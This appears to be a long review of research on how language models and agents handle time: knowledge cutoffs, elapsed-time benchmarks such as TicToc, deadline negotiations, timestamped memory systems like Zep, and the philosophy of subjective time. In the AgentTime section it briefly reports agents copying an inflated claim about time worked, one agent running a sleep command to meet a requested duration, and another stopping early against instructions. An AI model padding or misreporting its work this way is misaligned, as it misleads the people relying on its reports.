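- The 689 counterfactual questions depended on a later event without mentioning it. With a cutoff of 2018, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place should answer 2020, because it should not know that the Covid-19 pandemic would delay them until 2021. The success rate was 19.2%.

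The difference between these results helps explain those from FinDendro. A model told that it is 2022 can replace Donald Trump with Joe Biden because it knows both facts and roughly when each was true. For June's inflation rate, it has no older answer to use, so it has to produce a new one by reasoning only from what people knew in May, and the prompt doesn't remove the actual figure from its weights. The Olympics question is similar because the model has to set aside a pandemic that the prompt doesn't mention.

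Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. But simply telling a model to think step by step can lower its success rate. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that it halved GPT-4o's success rate on these questions, from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up later events while reasoning.

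Models did better when they were told to restate their cutoff in a sentence and then recall relevant facts with their years. This raised the counterfactual success rate to 66.4% for GPT-4o, and from 39% to 58.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. In a separate test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, while having it pretend that its cutoff was up to nine years before the event. The same method raised its average success rate from 72% to 89.5%. Even so, Llama sometimes confirmed a battle that took place after its pretended cutoff.

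These percentages depend heavily on the test. Gao and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it merely changed after the instruction, and with one prompt GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of their counterfactual questions. Asai and colleagues used the same prompt and measure on a selection of those questions and got 57%. They had kept only questions that every model could answer correctly without the instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

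A more reliable way to keep later facts out is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Qian and colleagues tested 11 such models, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. All scored between 25% and 30%, close to chance, both before and after their cutoffs. These models cannot reveal later facts, but they were also too small to have learned the earlier figures. The largest of known size has about 1.5 billion weights.

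## The TicToc experiment: do agents notice time passing in a conversation?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and decides when to use them. Suppose a user asks an agent with access to live market data for a company's share price, and later asks what 50 shares would cost. The price already in the conversation is good enough if five seconds have passed, but the agent should look it up again if five days have passed.

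The model does no processing between the two messages, so unless something in the conversation marks the gap, its input is the same after five seconds as after five days. It can then make two opposite errors. It may multiply a stale price by 50 and give the user a wrong total. Or it may fetch the list of United Nations member states a second time to answer another question about it three minutes later, which wastes time and money because the list cannot have changed.

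An agent that makes these errors may have no information about how much time has passed, or it may have that information and fail to use it. Adding timestamps fixes only the first problem. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving a model the time and checking whether its decisions improve.

### How TicToc compares models with people

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, ran this test with a set of conversations they call TicToc. They later expanded it from 34 scenarios to 76 and published the revised study as *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* in July 2026. The scenarios differ in how quickly the information goes out of date, and the researchers chose the gaps before the user's last message to match:

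| Time sensitivity | Scenarios | Examples | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | UN membership, airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | 25 | Weather forecasts, hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High | 22 | Share prices, vital signs in intensive care | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

These are averages, and the actual gaps ranged from one to six of the same unit. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, following the researchers' examples. The researchers then removed flawed ones with the help of another model, which left 1,864. In each conversation, the agent has looked something up, and the user ends with a question that the agent could answer from the earlier result or from a new lookup. With three gaps per conversation, there were 5,592 cases.

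Students and paid online workers judged whether the agent should call the tool or answer directly, and could mark themselves as unsure. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference, 1,904 for a direct answer and 1,112 for a tool call.

A model that never called a tool would therefore agree with people 63% of the time while ignoring time altogether. To prevent this, the researchers scored the two kinds of case separately and averaged the results:

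normalized alignment rate = ½ × (share of "call" cases where the model calls + share of "answer" cases where it answers directly)

Suppose a model calls the tool in 40% of the cases where people wanted a call and in 20% of the cases where they didn't. It answers directly in the other 80% of the cases where they didn't, so its rate is ½ × (40% + 80%) = 60%. A model that never calls gets ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, and so does one that always calls. A model that calls at random 30% of the time gets ½ × (30% + 70%), again 50%. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model calls equally often whether or not people want it to.

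### More lookups, but hardly better ones

The researchers tested 18 models, including several from OpenAI and the Qwen family. Without timestamps, the best scored just above 55%. No model could have done very well without a clock, because the conversations looked the same however much time had passed.

The researchers then put a date and time on every message. OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen3 models improved, but none exceeded 65%. A model that scores 65% calls tools only 30 percentage points more often when people want a call than when they don't.

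With timestamps, most models called tools more often in both kinds of case. A model that used the length of the gap would have called them more after long gaps and less after short ones. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the gaps were similar in length. They may have treated the number of messages as a sign of age. If so, they would judge a fact to be older after 15 messages in three minutes than after two messages three days apart.

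When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time in a note such as "2 minutes passed", most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the rest gained at most 1% to 4%. Poor arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the low scores.

Letting models reason before deciding made little or no difference either. Six Qwen3 models quoted a timestamp in 1% to 3% of their written reasoning and used any word about time in 9% to 16%. These figures are consistent with the poor scores, though written reasoning can leave out things that affect a decision. The smaller models also sometimes acted against their own conclusions. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen3-1.7B decided in its reasoning to answer directly and then called the tool anyway, which accounted for 61% of its needless calls. The three largest models did this about 2% of the time.

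A one-line reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt gave examples, such as a garden assistant that has just found the soil wet and need not check again after five minutes, but should after four days. The longer prompt substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which must already have been able to use elapsed time but needed to be told that it mattered. Most other models barely changed.

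The human judges had similar help. Their instructions explained that time matters, gave examples of facts that go stale quickly and slowly, and told them to pay special attention to a badge showing the elapsed time. The main test therefore compared people who had instructions about time with models that had none. A model may also reasonably prefer to check again when a lookup takes little effort. But neither point explains why the detailed prompt helped most models so little.

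Training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred of two responses more likely, and they emphasized cases where people's preference was clear. They trained five models with up to 8 billion weights on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly after one pass through the training data. Because the test scenarios were new to them, the models had probably learned something general about when information goes stale.

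*TIME* (2026) trains a model to detect silence more directly. Its training conversations include timestamps on the user's messages and "ticks", which are turns that contain only a timestamp. The ticks record periods when nobody writes, so the model can respond to the silence.

### Preparing for an appointment that has passed

The models in TicToc could have read the timestamps and still misjudged how quickly hotel prices change. A calendar appointment avoids this problem because its date has either passed or not. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up for May 6, and saves notes on how to prepare. On June 5 the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The record doesn't show whether the check-up took place, so the agent should stop giving advice on preparing for it and should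 not assume that the user went.

The agents had a clock tool. Four of the five models showed their reasoning, and those four called the clock in 157 of 168 conversations where the prompt gave no date, but in only 30 of 168 where it did. They could detect that the date was missing and look it up. Yet in 42 of the 92 answers that models gave after the appointment date and after checking the clock, they still treated the appointment as upcoming.

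The researchers collected 346 answers from after the appointment date in which the model had the current date from the clock or the prompt. In 342, the model wrote in its reasoning that the appointment had passed, but 120 of the 346 answers still treated it as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, wrote that May 6 had passed, then told the user to copy out the details for May 6 and try again tomorrow.

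These models had a clock, read it correctly and drew the right conclusion, so they failed only in using that information. One possible cause is the wording of the saved notes, which included a plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow". As with "today" in an old email, a model can easily apply those words to the wrong day. Su and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

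How the researchers supplied the time made a large difference. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 out of 118. A note that gave both dates and stated whether the appointment had passed reduced it from 73 to zero out of 123. The reasoning models had usually worked out what the note said for themselves, so it probably helped by making the information harder to overlook. The note did not prevent the other mistake of assuming that the user had gone to the appointment. About 54% of the answers with the note used words associated with having completed it, although this count includes cautious phrasing such as "if you have already been".

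Only some models failed this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that the date had passed and then ignored that fact in 67% of its answers, and a large Qwen model did so in 60%. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, failed earlier because it never checked the clock after the appointment date, and it treated the appointment as upcoming in 25 of 26 answers.

### Negotiating against a deadline

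An agent may also have to keep track of time during a conversation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. Each pair had to agree on seven issues, including salary, vacation and start date. Each agent had a private table of the points each option was worth, and could walk away without a deal for 4,500 points.

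The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute. In one condition, the researchers told both agents the limit only at the start. In the other, they also added the remaining time to every message, such as "137 seconds left". They ran 100 negotiations for each limit in each condition.

Pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they knew only the time limit, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when they received updates. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions, but the agents with updates accepted them more often. When the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so it could negotiate well enough.

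The benefit varied by model. GPT-4.1 rose from 45% to 72% and GPT-5 mini from 12% to 27%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning stayed at about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached almost no deals even with updates, but it may have been too reluctant to settle, so this is weak evidence about its awareness of time.

The agents without updates appear to have lacked a clock, but they had a way to estimate the time. The instructions explained the rule of 150 words a minute. At that rate, 300 seconds allows 750 words, or about eight messages of the length GPT-5.1 usually wrote. In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to calculate the elapsed and remaining time before each move, and compared them with new runs of the original conditions:

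| Model | Told the limit once | Told to track the time | Given the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 did better when told to track the time on its own than when given a countdown, so its original problem was largely a failure to use information it had. For GPT-5 mini, the instruction was less effective than the countdown.

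Another variation replaced the countdown with a line telling GPT-5.1 that the deadline was approaching and that it should act urgently. This led to even more deals than giving the exact time did, although the line appeared on every message and so didn't indicate how much time was left. The model could hurry when told to, but often didn't infer from the time remaining that it should. In a negotiation with hours to spare, the same line would presumably have made it settle too early.

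The researchers did not test people under the same conditions. Human negotiators often settle near a deadline, but some might also lose track of time if they heard the limit only once and had no watch.

### Can a model tell how long its own work takes?

A model also gets no signal of time passing while it writes. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that the same 200 tokens (words or parts of words) of code might take 4 seconds to generate on one machine and 20 on another. The prompt doesn't identify the machine the model is running on.

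Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The median estimate was about six times too high for GPT-5 and nearly four times too high for GPT-4o. The models may have been drawing on how long such tasks take people. They also seemed to confuse difficulty with duration. In 11 pairs where the task labeled harder was quicker, GPT-5 identified the slower task only twice, though 11 pairs are too few to establish how often this happens. Even when asked afterward, GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

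Newer agents leave more evidence of time in their transcripts. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. Their answers were close when they had the full record, which included tool call durations and file save times. Many agents searched it for such clues. Without these clues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of more than five, and the other two were typically off by a factor of about 2.6.

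This is the clearest evidence that the agents lack a clock, because the same agents answered well when they had the information. Their remaining accuracy may come partly from the length of the transcript, since longer transcripts usually cover more time. Agents can also copy estimates from each other. An earlier post about the same project, *your agents are not time aware*, describes a group in which one agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

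Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could all check a clock. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable less than twice as long.

Fable may have finished early because the work was done, not because it misjudged the time. Requests to work longer left the score unchanged on nearly two thirds of tasks, so stopping early was often sensible, even though it went against the instruction. Its overruns are better evidence of how it tracks time. Given a clock tool and 75 seconds for a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, then began counting from that moment.

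Astra's punctuality doesn't show that it can sense time without a clock. When it estimated beforehand how long tasks with no set duration would take, it was typically off by a factor of nearly three. In 14 of the 158 timed runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the work and then ran a sleep command.

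## Timestamps in agent memory: LongMemEval and Zep

An agent's weights don't change when a conversation ends, so it needs a store outside the model to remember a user from one month to the next. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides this kind of memory into three stages. Software saves each conversation as one or more entries (indexing), searches for the entries relevant to a new question (retrieval), and passes them with the question to a language model, which writes an answer (reading).

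To place a past event in time, the system saves each entry with a timestamp, passes the timestamp to the model when it retrieves the entry, and relies on the model to compare it with the current date. The models in TicToc often used timestamps poorly, even within a single conversation. In a long-term store, the timestamp may also be the date of something other than the event.

### Three entries about a new job

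Suppose an agent saved these messages from a user in 2026:

| Saved on | Message |
|---|---|
| Friday, August 28 | "I handed in my notice today." |
| Thursday, September 10 | "I start my new job next Monday." |
| Saturday, September 12 | "I flew home from Lisbon today." |

On Monday, November 16, the user asks how long they have been in the new job. The agent retrieves the second entry, works out that the Monday after September 10 was September 14, and subtracts to get exactly nine weeks.

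If nothing has converted "next Monday" into a date, a model that is given only the words, or fails to use the date beside them, may count from today and calculate that the job starts on November 23. The agents that Su and colleagues tested may have made the same mistake with notes about "tonight" and "tomorrow".

A different error occurs if the system keeps only the time of saving and treats it as the date of the event. The first day at work then becomes September 10. This four-day error barely affects an answer of nine weeks, but it reverses the order of two events, because the user flew home before starting the job. The error can also be much larger, since the system would date "I got married last summer" to the day the user typed it.

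Finally, the agent may have saved everything correctly but have today's date wrong. If it assumes the year is 2025, it will say the job starts in about ten months. It will still put the three events in the right order and count 17 days from the resignation to the first day at work, because neither depends on today's date.

| What the agent does | First day at work | Answer on November 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
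| Resolves "next Monday" from the message date | September 14 | Nine weeks |
| Resolves "next Monday" from today's date | November 23 | Starts in a week |
| Uses the time of saving | September 10 | Nine weeks and four days |
| Has the right entry but assumes it is 2025 | September 14 | Starts in about ten months |

Some relative dates are ambiguous. Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), in *TReMu*, point out that "last Monday", said on a Tuesday, could mean the day before or the Monday of the previous week, and suggest that an agent could ask which one the user means. Even an entry with the correct date may only record a plan. Nothing in this store shows that the user actually started work on September 14.

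### How much it helps to resolve dates when saving

Ge and colleagues measured the difference with LoCoMo, a collection of long simulated conversations between pairs of people. The conversations average about 300 turns, spread over 19 sessions and a few months. The researchers used GPT-4o, then manual checks, to produce 600 multiple-choice questions about when something happened, which of two events came first, or how much time passed between them.

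Their system, TReMu, has a model summarize each session and attach each event to the date when it happened. In one conversation, Sharon mentions on March 16, 2020, a survival course that started on March 12, and the summary places its start under March 12. To answer a question, the model writes a short Python program that does the date arithmetic. The researchers compared this with simpler methods:

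| What GPT-4o worked from | Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Direct answer | 29.8% |
| Whole conversation | Step-by-step reasoning | 61.7% |
| Ordinary summaries | Step-by-step reasoning | 41.7% |
| Summaries with event dates | Step-by-step reasoning | 71.5% |
| Summaries with event dates | Python | 77.7% |

The two middle rows about summaries differ only in how the system saved its memories, and including event dates raised the score by 30 percentage points. Using Python raised it by another six, mainly on questions about the time between events. Ordinary summaries did worse than the whole conversation, probably because they left out details about time that later reasoning couldn't recover.

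The method depends on a model that can resolve dates. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, event dates raised accuracy by only about two points, from 28.5% to 30.7%. A wrongly resolved date is also hard to notice later, because it looks the same in the store as a correct one.

Other ways of saving memories can lose dates too. *MemTab* (2026) describes a method that splits conversations into isolated statements, which make convenient search results. The method did poorly on temporal questions because the statements lost the order of the conversation and the session dates.

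### How LongMemEval tests memory for time

LongMemEval consists of 500 questions, each with its own history of dated conversations between a user and an assistant. Human experts wrote the questions, starting from a model's suggestions, and split each answer into pieces of evidence. A model then worked each piece into a conversation about something else. For example, a user who has bought a car might mention it while asking for help with insurance. The researchers edited these conversations and scattered them among unrelated ones. The standard version has about 50 sessions per question, or 115,000 tokens, and a longer version has 500 sessions.

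LongMemEval tests five abilities, including keeping up with changed facts and declining to answer when the history lacks the information. Its 133 temporal reasoning questions rely on both the session timestamps and the times a user mentions. They often require information from several sessions, as when a user asks for the order of four flights. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

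LongMemEval's temporal questions are easier than the same questions would be in ordinary use, because the standard prompt, which *TiMem* (2026) reproduces, gives the current date and the grader accepts temporal answers that are off by one. A system that would assume the wrong year without being given the date could still get a perfect score, so the benchmark tests whether a system can use the current date but not whether it can find it.

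Wu and colleagues also tested a way to search by time. A question such as "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" resembles every stored conversation about restaurants, so a search for similar wording returns too many of them. The researchers indexed each entry by the dates of the events in it. GPT-4o then turned the question into a range of dates, and the system dropped most entries outside that range.

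On the longer histories, this increased recall (the share of the needed evidence that the search found) by an average of 6.8% when each entry was a whole session and 11.3% when each entry was a single exchange. These are relative increases, equal to about five and six percentage points respectively. Most of the gain for single exchanges came from one of four comparisons, in which recall rose from 55.0% to 72.2%. In another, recall fell slightly.

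The search also needed a strong model to choose the dates. When Llama 3.1 8B chose them, recall fell in seven of eight comparisons, because the model often missed clues about time or made up a range. A wrong range is worse than none, since it can exclude the entry that contains the answer.

Finding only some of the evidence is often not enough. An agent that retrieves three of the four flights may put them in the right order and still give the wrong answer. *MGMem* (2026) reports that its system's top five results included at least one needed session for 92% of temporal questions, but every needed session for only 68%. Even with every needed session, the model answered only 77% correctly.

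### How Zep records when a fact was true

A single date per entry works for an event such as a flight, but not for a job, which lasts months or years. As *Time and Space* (2026) notes, a timestamp on a memory does not give the period during which a fact was true. To record that period, Zep, a commercial memory service for agents, stores facts with start and end dates.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that stores information as a knowledge graph, a network whose points represent people, companies and other things and whose lines represent facts that connect them. A language model extracts the facts from each message and uses the message's timestamp to resolve phrases such as "next Thursday". Each fact can have four dates. Two mark when the fact started and stopped being true, which the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls valid time. The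 other two record when the system added the fact and stopped treating it as current, which the survey calls transaction time.

Suppose the user in the earlier example had named the new employer, Alder, on September 10. On December 2, the user writes, "I moved to Birch on November 23." Zep adds the new fact and has a language model compare it with related ones. If the model finds that the two contradict each other, Zep ends the old fact on the date the new one begins:

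| Fact | True from | True until | Added | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user works for Alder | September 14 | November 23 | September 10 | December 2 |
| The user works for Birch | November 23 | – | December 2 | – |

Zep keeps the old fact, so an agent can still say where the user worked in October. The two sets of dates also show that on November 27 the user was already working for Birch but the agent's records still listed Alder. If the agent sent a document to Alder's office that day, someone could see from the transaction dates that it had not yet learned about the move.

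Some of these dates are guesses. If the user left Alder on October 30 and took three weeks off without mentioning it, Zep would still show the job ending on November 23. Under the published instructions, the model also uses the message date as the start of any fact stated in the present tense, so a user who says "I work for Alder" after three years there would appear to have started that day. If a message gives only a year, the model enters midnight on January 1 of that year.

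When two facts conflict, Zep also favors the newer one. This is right when a user changes jobs, but it also lets a slip of the tongue replace a correct fact. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. Zep searches for similar words, similar meanings and nearby points in the graph, then gives the model each fact with its dates. Unlike Wu and colleagues' method, it does not first narrow the search to a period.

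Rasmussen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the standard version of LongMemEval. It answered 62.4% of temporal questions correctly with Zep and 45.1% when it read the whole history. On all questions, the scores were 71.2% and 60.2%. Responses took less than three seconds with Zep and 29 seconds with the whole history.

These results do not show how much the four dates contributed, because the researchers did not test Zep without them. Zep's answers also drew on about 1,600 tokens instead of 115,000, and the shorter context alone may have helped. On questions about changed facts, where start and end dates should be especially useful, Zep gained five points with GPT-4o but lost more than two with GPT-4o mini. It also did worse on questions about what the assistant had said. All five authors work for the company that sells Zep, so it is important to test it independently.

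### Temporal scores in 2026

Later figures for Zep differ widely. *Leto* (2026), which introduces a competing system, ran Zep on LongMemEval and reports an overall score of 43.2%, well below the 61.2% for plain retrieval, which searches the saved conversations without building a graph. Supermemory (2026), another vendor, still listed the 71.2% from January 2025 in a comparison that November, alongside 94.0% for its own product. The systems in that comparison used different models to write the answers, so differences in score don't reflect memory quality alone. Neither source gives a separate figure for Zep on temporal questions.

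Vendors have also disputed each other's scores on LoCoMo. In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep objected to a test of its product by Mem0, a rival, then corrected an error in its own calculation and gave a score of 75.1%. Zep later reported 80%. Mem0's *ai memory benchmarks* lists a claimed score of 94.7% for Zep in 2026.

More useful evidence comes from studies that ran several systems under the same conditions. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, a project of the Mila research institute and Mozilla, used GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off. *Reglos* (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B. Both studies include a system that the researchers built themselves, as does *Leto*. Their results for LongMemEval's temporal questions are:

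| System | Correct answers | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Reglos | 84.2% | Its own developers |
| EverOS | 83.5% | Developers of Reglos |
| Plain retrieval | 75.2% | Developers of Reglos |
| Leto | 73.7% | Its own developers |
| Hindsight | 62.4% | Developers of Leto |
| MilaMem | 60.9% | Its own developers |
| HippoRAG 2 | 51.9% | Developers of MilaMem |
| Letta | 44.4% | Developers of MilaMem |
| Mem0 | 43.6% | Developers of Reglos |
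| Whole history, as far as it fits | 39.1% | Developers of MilaMem |

The strongest result for a system tested by outsiders is EverOS's 83.5%. Reglos's developers, who ran the test, had no reason to exaggerate that score, and their own system beat it by one question out of 133. Plain retrieval came within 12 questions of the top score, so a capable model can answer most temporal questions from ordinary dated conversations. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, did much worse in the same test.

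Scores from different studies are harder to compare. Goel and colleagues turned reasoning off, and reasoning alone doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on temporal questions in tests by Ge and colleagues. MilaMem and HippoRAG 2 each retrieved at least some of the evidence for more than 99% of all LongMemEval questions, so their low temporal scores must come mainly from failing to retrieve the rest or from mistakes in using the evidence.

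Goel and colleagues also used BEAM, a benchmark with longer conversations. On conversations of about a million tokens, HippoRAG 2 had the best score on temporal questions, 52.9%, but no system got more than about 7% of the questions about the order of events right. Each system could retrieve at most ten memories per request, which may be too few to cover a long series of events, and dates only help an agent sort the events it has retrieved.

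### How people work out when something happened

People can also look up dates in a diary, but they seldom remember events with dates attached, and mostly reconstruct when something happened. In *Time in Autobiographical Memory* (2004), the psychologist William Friedman reviewed laboratory studies and studies of people's memories of their own lives. He concluded that the findings do not support a "uniform time-tagging mechanism" or a memory store arranged chronologically.

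Friedman (1993), in *Memory for the time of past events*, distinguishes three kinds of information people might use to judge when an event happened. Distance is an impression of how long ago the event was. Location is its place in a pattern such as the day, the week or the school year. Relative time is whether it came before or after another event. Friedman considers location the most important, though people also have some information about order, distance and specific dates.

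If you ask someone when they started a job, they might remember that it was warm, that the school year had just begun and that they had recently returned from Lisbon. They also know that jobs usually start on a Monday. These clues suggest a Monday in September, but they could easily get the year wrong, because a Monday in September could be in any year.

*Development of temporal reconstructive abilities* (2005) says the best evidence for this account comes from asking people how they arrived at a date. Such reports may exaggerate the role of reasoning, since people can describe only the steps they notice. In *A Distributed Representation of Internal Time* (2015), Howard, Shankar and colleagues propose that memory does keep a record of what happened when, which becomes less accurate for events further in the past. Even on their account, the record is a blurred timeline without calendar dates.

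Agents with stored memory also reconstruct dates, as when Zep works out what "last summer" meant. But they usually do it once, when saving the entry, and then reuse the result. A person reconstructs the date when recalling the event and can use anything learned since. Someone who later finds a boarding pass from Lisbon may revise the date of the new job, but an agent would keep the old date unless its software checked earlier entries against the new evidence.

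People also have to work out whether an event is past or future. Friedman (2005), in *Developmental and cognitive perspectives on humans’ sense of the times of past and future events*, reports that young children have trouble telling whether some events have happened or are still to come, and suggests that they may first need the concepts of past and future. An agent likewise has to work this out by comparing an entry's date with the current date each time it reads the entry.

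### What a timestamp supplies

An agent can use two accurate timestamps to work out the order of two events and the time between them. If it knows the current date, it needs only one accurate timestamp to tell whether an event is past or future and how far away it is. This is the part of temporal self-location that stored memory can provide, and an agent can calculate the distance far more precisely than most people, few of whom could say without a calendar that they had been in a job for exactly nine weeks.

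The same calculation works for any dated event, whoever took part in it. Rasmussen and colleagues use two examples to show how Zep handles dates: "Alan Turing was born on June 23, 1912" and "I started my new job two weeks ago". Zep stores both in the same format. Its developers compare its two kinds of storage to episodic and semantic memory, and they call each piece of raw input an "episode". But an episode can be a message, a document or a business record, so an agent may have an episode for a sale that took place before the agent was installed.

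The dates in such a store are calendar dates, which Tulving distinguished from a person's own past and future. A system could label the conversations the agent took part in, but the label would be another stored fact, and a developer could attach it to any conversation. In LongMemEval, similarly, systems answer questions about a history they never took part in. Models and researchers wrote the evidence conversations, and the benchmark's software gave every session a plausible date.

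## Is knowing the date part of subjective time?

An agent with a clock and a timestamped store can work out that a user started a job exactly nine weeks ago. Researchers disagree about what awareness of subjective time consists of, and so about whether this ability gives the agent any part of what Tulving called chronesthesia. Some treat dates as ordinary facts outside it. But one can also argue that being aware of a past requires placing it relative to a present, which would make locating oneself in time a necessary part. Other researchers think that imagination matters more than time, or that Tulving's concept is too flawed to have parts.

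### Dates as plain facts

Knowing when an event happened and reliving it are arguably separate capacities, because people can have either without the other.

Reiff and Scheerer, whose work Tulving drew on, called memories *remembrances* if they carry an "autobiographic index", or sense of belonging to one's own life, and *memoria* if they don't. Hoerl and McCormack explain that the dates of events are memoria, like arithmetic and telephone numbers. This can be true even of events in one's own life. In *Autonoetic consciousness*, Klein (2015) describes someone who knows that they saw Jimi Hendrix in concert during high school but cannot recollect being there. Since they were in high school from 1966 to 1970, they conclude that the concert was in the late 1960s.

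But many vivid memories have no date. *Journeying to the past* (Trakas, 2023) compares mental time travel with time travel in fiction. In the German series *Dark*, a boy travels to another year by passing through a cave, and learns that he has done so only when he sees a newspaper. Trakas argues that someone remembering a swim with friends similarly needs only to feel that the swim happened before the present.

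These examples concern the date of a past event. *The Role of Subjective Temporality in Future-Oriented Mental Time Travel* (Klein and Steindam, 2016) comes closer to the question of knowing today's date. Klein and Steindam distinguish "lived time", in which a person feels that they are experiencing their future in advance, from "known time", which a person works out. In their example of known time, someone knows that town hall meetings are on Mondays and that today is Saturday, and concludes that the next meeting is in two days. This form of temporal self-location requires only inference. An agent does much the same when it reads the date in its system prompt and subtracts one date from another.

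The clinical evidence is less clear, because people who lose lived time also tend to be poor at dates, as K.C. was with his age. D.B., who lost his episodic memory after a cardiac arrest, could explain what the past and the future are, but tests showed that he was severely disoriented in time. Klein also reproduces a conversation with H.M., who became amnesic in 1953 when surgeons removed tissue from both of his temporal lobes. At 50, H.M. thought he was about 33. Asked for the year of his operation, he guessed 1978.

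H.M. had the surgery in his mid-twenties, decades before 1978, which was roughly the year of the conversation. If he had been 33, the year would have been about 1960, and an operation in 1978 would still have been far in the future. His two answers implied different current dates, much as a language model's verb tenses and direct answers can.

One capacity might underlie both losses if they always occurred together, but amnesia alone could also explain the wrong dates, as it could in K.C.'s case. H.M. described his estimate of his age as "sort of a natural deduction", which suggests he was reasoning from the little he knew.

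H.M. described his father's guns and their hunting trips in detail, but most researchers now think he knew these things as facts and did not relive them, so he isn't a clear example of someone who remembers the past vividly but is wrong about the year. Healthy people provide only mild examples. Someone who writes last year's date in the first week of January still remembers New Year's Eve, and nobody would doubt their awareness of the past.

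Hoerl and McCormack agree that dates lie outside the core of episodic memory, but they resist dividing that core any further. Researchers who study animals often define episodic memory as a record of what happened, where and when. Hoerl and McCormack argue that such a record is neither sufficient nor necessary, because a person can know all three as facts without remembering the event, and people often remember an event without knowing when it happened. They read Tulving as saying that remembering involves a single awareness of oneself in time, rather than a neutral record with a feeling attached.

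The patient R.B. is a difficult case for that view. After a car hit him while he was cycling, he could describe studying with friends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the scene felt like something his parents might have told him about their own college days. He accepted that it came from his past because it fitted with everything else he knew. He seems to have kept the content of the memory but lost the sense that it was his. A defender of Tulving could reply that R.B. had lost the whole awareness and kept only detailed knowledge. Hoerl and McCormack admit that it is hard to say what this undivided awareness is.

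If knowing the date is separate from chronesthesia, a machine needs only a clock and dated records to locate itself in time. To have chronesthesia, it would have to experience some of those records as its own past, and more accurate dates would not help it do that.

### Does having a past require a "now"?

The opposing argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To remember an event as past is to treat it as earlier than the present.
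2. Treating an event as earlier than the present requires some grasp of the present.
3. Therefore, anyone who is aware of their past has located themselves in time, at least to that extent.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a person must know the date. Thinking of a moment as "now" is different from thinking of it as "noon" or "2026", as Perry's example of the professor illustrates.

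Suppose a woman wakes in June from a three-month coma and believes it is still March. She remembers her February birthday as well as ever and looks forward to a trip in April. She is wrong about the date, so she is anticipating a trip whose date has passed, but she still has a sense of past, present and future.

Locating oneself in time therefore has two components. One is having a present, relative to which other events are past or future, and the other is knowing its date. The argument shows that the first is part of being aware of one's past, but not the second.

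Memory helps people keep track of the date, because whatever they remember must already have happened. If the woman thought it was twenty years earlier than it was, she would have to treat two decades of her own memories as false or as still to come. This is a good reason to expect that people with normal memory will rarely be wrong by decades. It does not show that knowing the date is part of subjective time, because two capacities can support each other without one being part of the other.

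Flashbacks can also separate knowing the date from subjective time. Trakas describes a woman who had once been attacked by a bull. At a gas station, she had a flashback so immediate that she sprayed another customer with diesel fuel. For a moment, a past event did not seem past to her. There is no sign that she had forgotten the year, and being told the date would not have helped.

### Updating the present and reasoning about other times

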